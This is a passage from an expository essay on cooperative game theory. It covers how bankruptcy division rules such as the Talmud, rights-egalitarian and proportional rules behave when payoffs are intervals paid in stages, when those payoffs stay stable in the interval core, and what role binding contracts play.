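The Talmud's rule, by contrast, pays everyone equally up to half of their claim, as long as the estate is at most half of the total claims. *Stochastic Bankruptcy Games* (Habis and Herings, 2012) applies it to the Talmud's own case of three widows with claims of 100, 200 and 300. An estate of 200 gives them 50, 75 and 75. But if the estate arrives in two instalments of 100, and the widows apply the rule each time to what they are still owed, each gets 33⅓ from each instalment, or 66⅔ in total. Players who choose this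 rule must therefore also agree on when payments are made.

Totals can also fall between two dates, and then the players have to give money back. Alparslan Gök turns for this case to the rights-egalitarian rule of Herrero, Maschler and Villar, which gives player i

d_i + (E − Σ d_j)/n.

Each player receives their claim, plus or minus an equal share of the difference between the estate and the sum of the claims. The formula works even if the estate or some of the claims are negative. Alparslan Gök applies it to totals of 85, 55 and 60 and gets payoffs of (−5, 25, 40), so player 1 has to pay 5 despite being promised at least 3⅓.

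The fall from 85 to 55 does not cause player 1's loss, although Alparslan Gök concludes that totals which rise and fall need better rules. After each round of this rule, all players are short of the top of their interval by the same amount, so player i always ends up with b_i − (U(N) − R)/n, however the total moved along the way. A total of 60 is 30 short of 90, so each player gets 10 less than their top. Player 1's top is only 5, so player 1 ends up with −5, the same as from a single payment at a total of 60. Even the steady rise to 80 would leave player 1 with only 1⅔ under this rule.

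If the total can fall, the players can apply their rule on each date to the whole total so far, as if it were final, and each player receives or returns the difference from what they already hold. With the proportional rule and totals of 85, 55 and 60, player 1 holds about 4.79, then 3.54, then 3.75. With any of the three standard rules, each player's holding stays inside their interval on every date as long as the total stays inside w(N), and the final payoffs depend only on the final total.

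### Totals outside the promised range

If the group earns more than U(N), Alparslan Gök proposes that each player receive the high end of their payoff interval plus an equal share of the surplus. In the example, a total of 96 would give payoffs of (7, 37, 52).

For totals below L(N), one proposal is the mirror image, in which each player receives their low end minus an equal share of the shortfall. This can fail in the same way as before. If the group earns 35, it is 15 short, so each player loses 5 and player 1 owes 1⅔.

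Alparslan Gök also proposes using rules made for bankruptcies with uncertain claims. In *Fair Bankruptcy Solutions Under Interval Uncertainty*, Pham, Kosheleva and Kreinovich argue that the only fair division then makes payments proportional to a weighted average of each creditor's lowest and highest possible claims, as in the Hurwicz criterion. If all the weight is on the low ends, a total of 35 gives every player 70% of their low end, or (2⅓, 12⅚, 19⅚), and no player ever has to pay. Any other weight would usually make the payoffs jump as the total drops below 50. For instance, with all the weight on the high ends, player 1 would get about 2.78 from a total just under 50, but 3⅓ from exactly 50.

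### Whether anyone would leave afterwards

All of these procedures keep the players inside their intervals. Whether the payoffs are also stable depends on what the smaller coalitions turn out to be worth. When all worths rise in step, proportional payment from an interval-core agreement is stable, because it gives each coalition S at least (1 − θ)·L(S) + θ·U(S), which is then its worth. The payment is still enough if S turns out to be worth less. *It therefore suffices that no smaller coalition has risen further through its own interval than the total has risen through w(N).*

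No other payment rule has this guarantee, even if every worth is the same fraction of the way up its interval. Suppose two players have solo worths of [0, 3] and [0, 1] and a joint worth of [0, 4]. The only interval-core agreement is ([0, 3], [0, 1]). If every worth turns out to be the midpoint of its interval, the total is 2 and the players could earn 1.5 and 0.5 alone. Proportional payment gives them these amounts. Equal awards give (1, 1), which is less than player 1 could earn alone, and equal losses give (2, 0), which is less than player 2 could earn alone. The same construction works for any list of claims, since there is always a game in which each player's solo interval runs from 0 to their claim and the solo intervals add up to the joint interval. If every worth is the fraction θ of the way up its interval, the only stable payoff gives each player the fraction θ of their claim.

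Habis and Herings reach a different conclusion for bankruptcies. In their model, creditors can't make binding agreements before they know the state of the world, and a group can object in advance if it has a better plan that would also hold up in every state. Of the rules they tested, which include the three above, only constrained equal awards is immune to such objections. But a group of creditors that leaves can count only on what remains after everyone else's claims are paid in full, and every rule they consider satisfies the core conditions once the state is known. Smaller coalitions in an interval game can have much better alternatives, so the result gives creditors a reason to prefer constrained equal awards but doesn't give business partners one.

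The payment rule also can't make an unstable agreement stable. In Alparslan Gök's example, the interval Shapley value gives players 2 and 3 [46⅔, 85] in total, although they can earn [50, 90] without player 1. If they could have earned the same 60 by themselves, all three payoff vectors in the first table are unstable, because they give players 2 and 3 only 56¼, 55 and 56⅔. Shino and colleagues leave open when the payoffs of their Shapley mapping lie in the core at every total. Proportional payment from the interval Shapley value gives the same payoffs as their mapping, so the example shows that these payoffs can lie outside the core even when all worths rise in step.

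When the worths vary separately, even an interval-core agreement with proportional payment can fail. The partners' agreement ([1, 3], [9, 9]) leaves partner 1 with R − 9:

| Total | Partner 1 receives | Partner 1's solo worth if worths rise in step | Partner 1's highest possible solo worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At a total of 10, partner 1 may therefore receive 2 less than they would alone. Changing the rule would not help, because at the lowest total every rule gives each partner only the low end of their interval.

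An agreement is safe for all possible worths, under every payment rule that respects the intervals, exactly when, for each smaller coalition, the members' low ends add up to at least the coalition's highest worth. The condition is necessary because the total may be L(N), which leaves each player with only their low end, while any given coalition has its highest worth. It is sufficient because nobody ever receives less than their low end. Such agreements exist exactly when the game is strongly balanced. For the partners, ([5, 6], [5, 6]) meets this condition, as does any agreement that adds up to [10, 12] and gives partner 1 a low end between 3 and 5.

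### Binding contracts

Defenders of interval payoffs can reply that partner 1 signed a binding contract for [1, 3] and has to accept 1 rather than leave. Alparslan Gök and colleagues present interval solutions as a tool for settling cooperation through such contracts. Alparslan Gök adds that the players usually learn only the worth of the grand coalition, so partner 1 could seldom show that the solo business would have made 3.

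This is a good reply for a single venture, because by the time the partners know the total, it is too late for partner 1 to spend the year alone. Habis and Herings doubt that players can commit in advance, partly because an outside court may be unable to verify which state of the world has occurred, but a contract that depends only on R largely avoids this problem.

The reply is weaker if the business continues. Partner 1 can quit without proof that would satisfy a court. If the alternative was a bakery, seeing that the other bakeries in town are doing well may be enough. Payment in stages makes this more pressing, since every evaluation date is another chance to reconsider.

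Without a binding contract, even an agreement that every player wants can fail. *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty* (Habis and Herings, 2011) gives an example with two players who always earn 1 together. In one state, player 1 could earn 1 alone and player 2 nothing, and in the other state it is the reverse. The states are equally likely and both players dislike risk, so both would like to agree on ½ each. But whichever state occurs, one of them can earn 1 alone and will refuse to share it.

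A binding contract would solve their problem, but the interval core excludes it. As an interval game, the example has solo worths of [0, 1] each and a joint worth of [1, 1]. Its interval core is empty because the highest solo worths add up to 2. Neither a sure ½ nor [0, 1] is weakly better than the other, although any player with an optimism weight of at most ½ would be content with the sure ½. The interval core can therefore be too strict for players who can bind themselves, since it excludes insurance that both of them want. It can also be too lenient for players who can't, since it includes agreements such as ([1, 3], [9, 9]).

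Alparslan Gök also considers the rare case in which the players learn more than the total. If they learn every worth, they can apply an ordinary solution to the selection that has occurred. If they learn only some of the worths, they can use a solution for games in which only certain coalitions can form. This advice is hard to reconcile with a binding contract. Suppose the partners have signed ([1, 3], [9, 9]) and then learn that the business has earned 10, and that alone partner 1 could have made 3 and partner 2 could have made 2. The Shapley value of that game is (5.5, 4.5), but partner 2 holds a contract for 9 and has no reason to accept 4.5.
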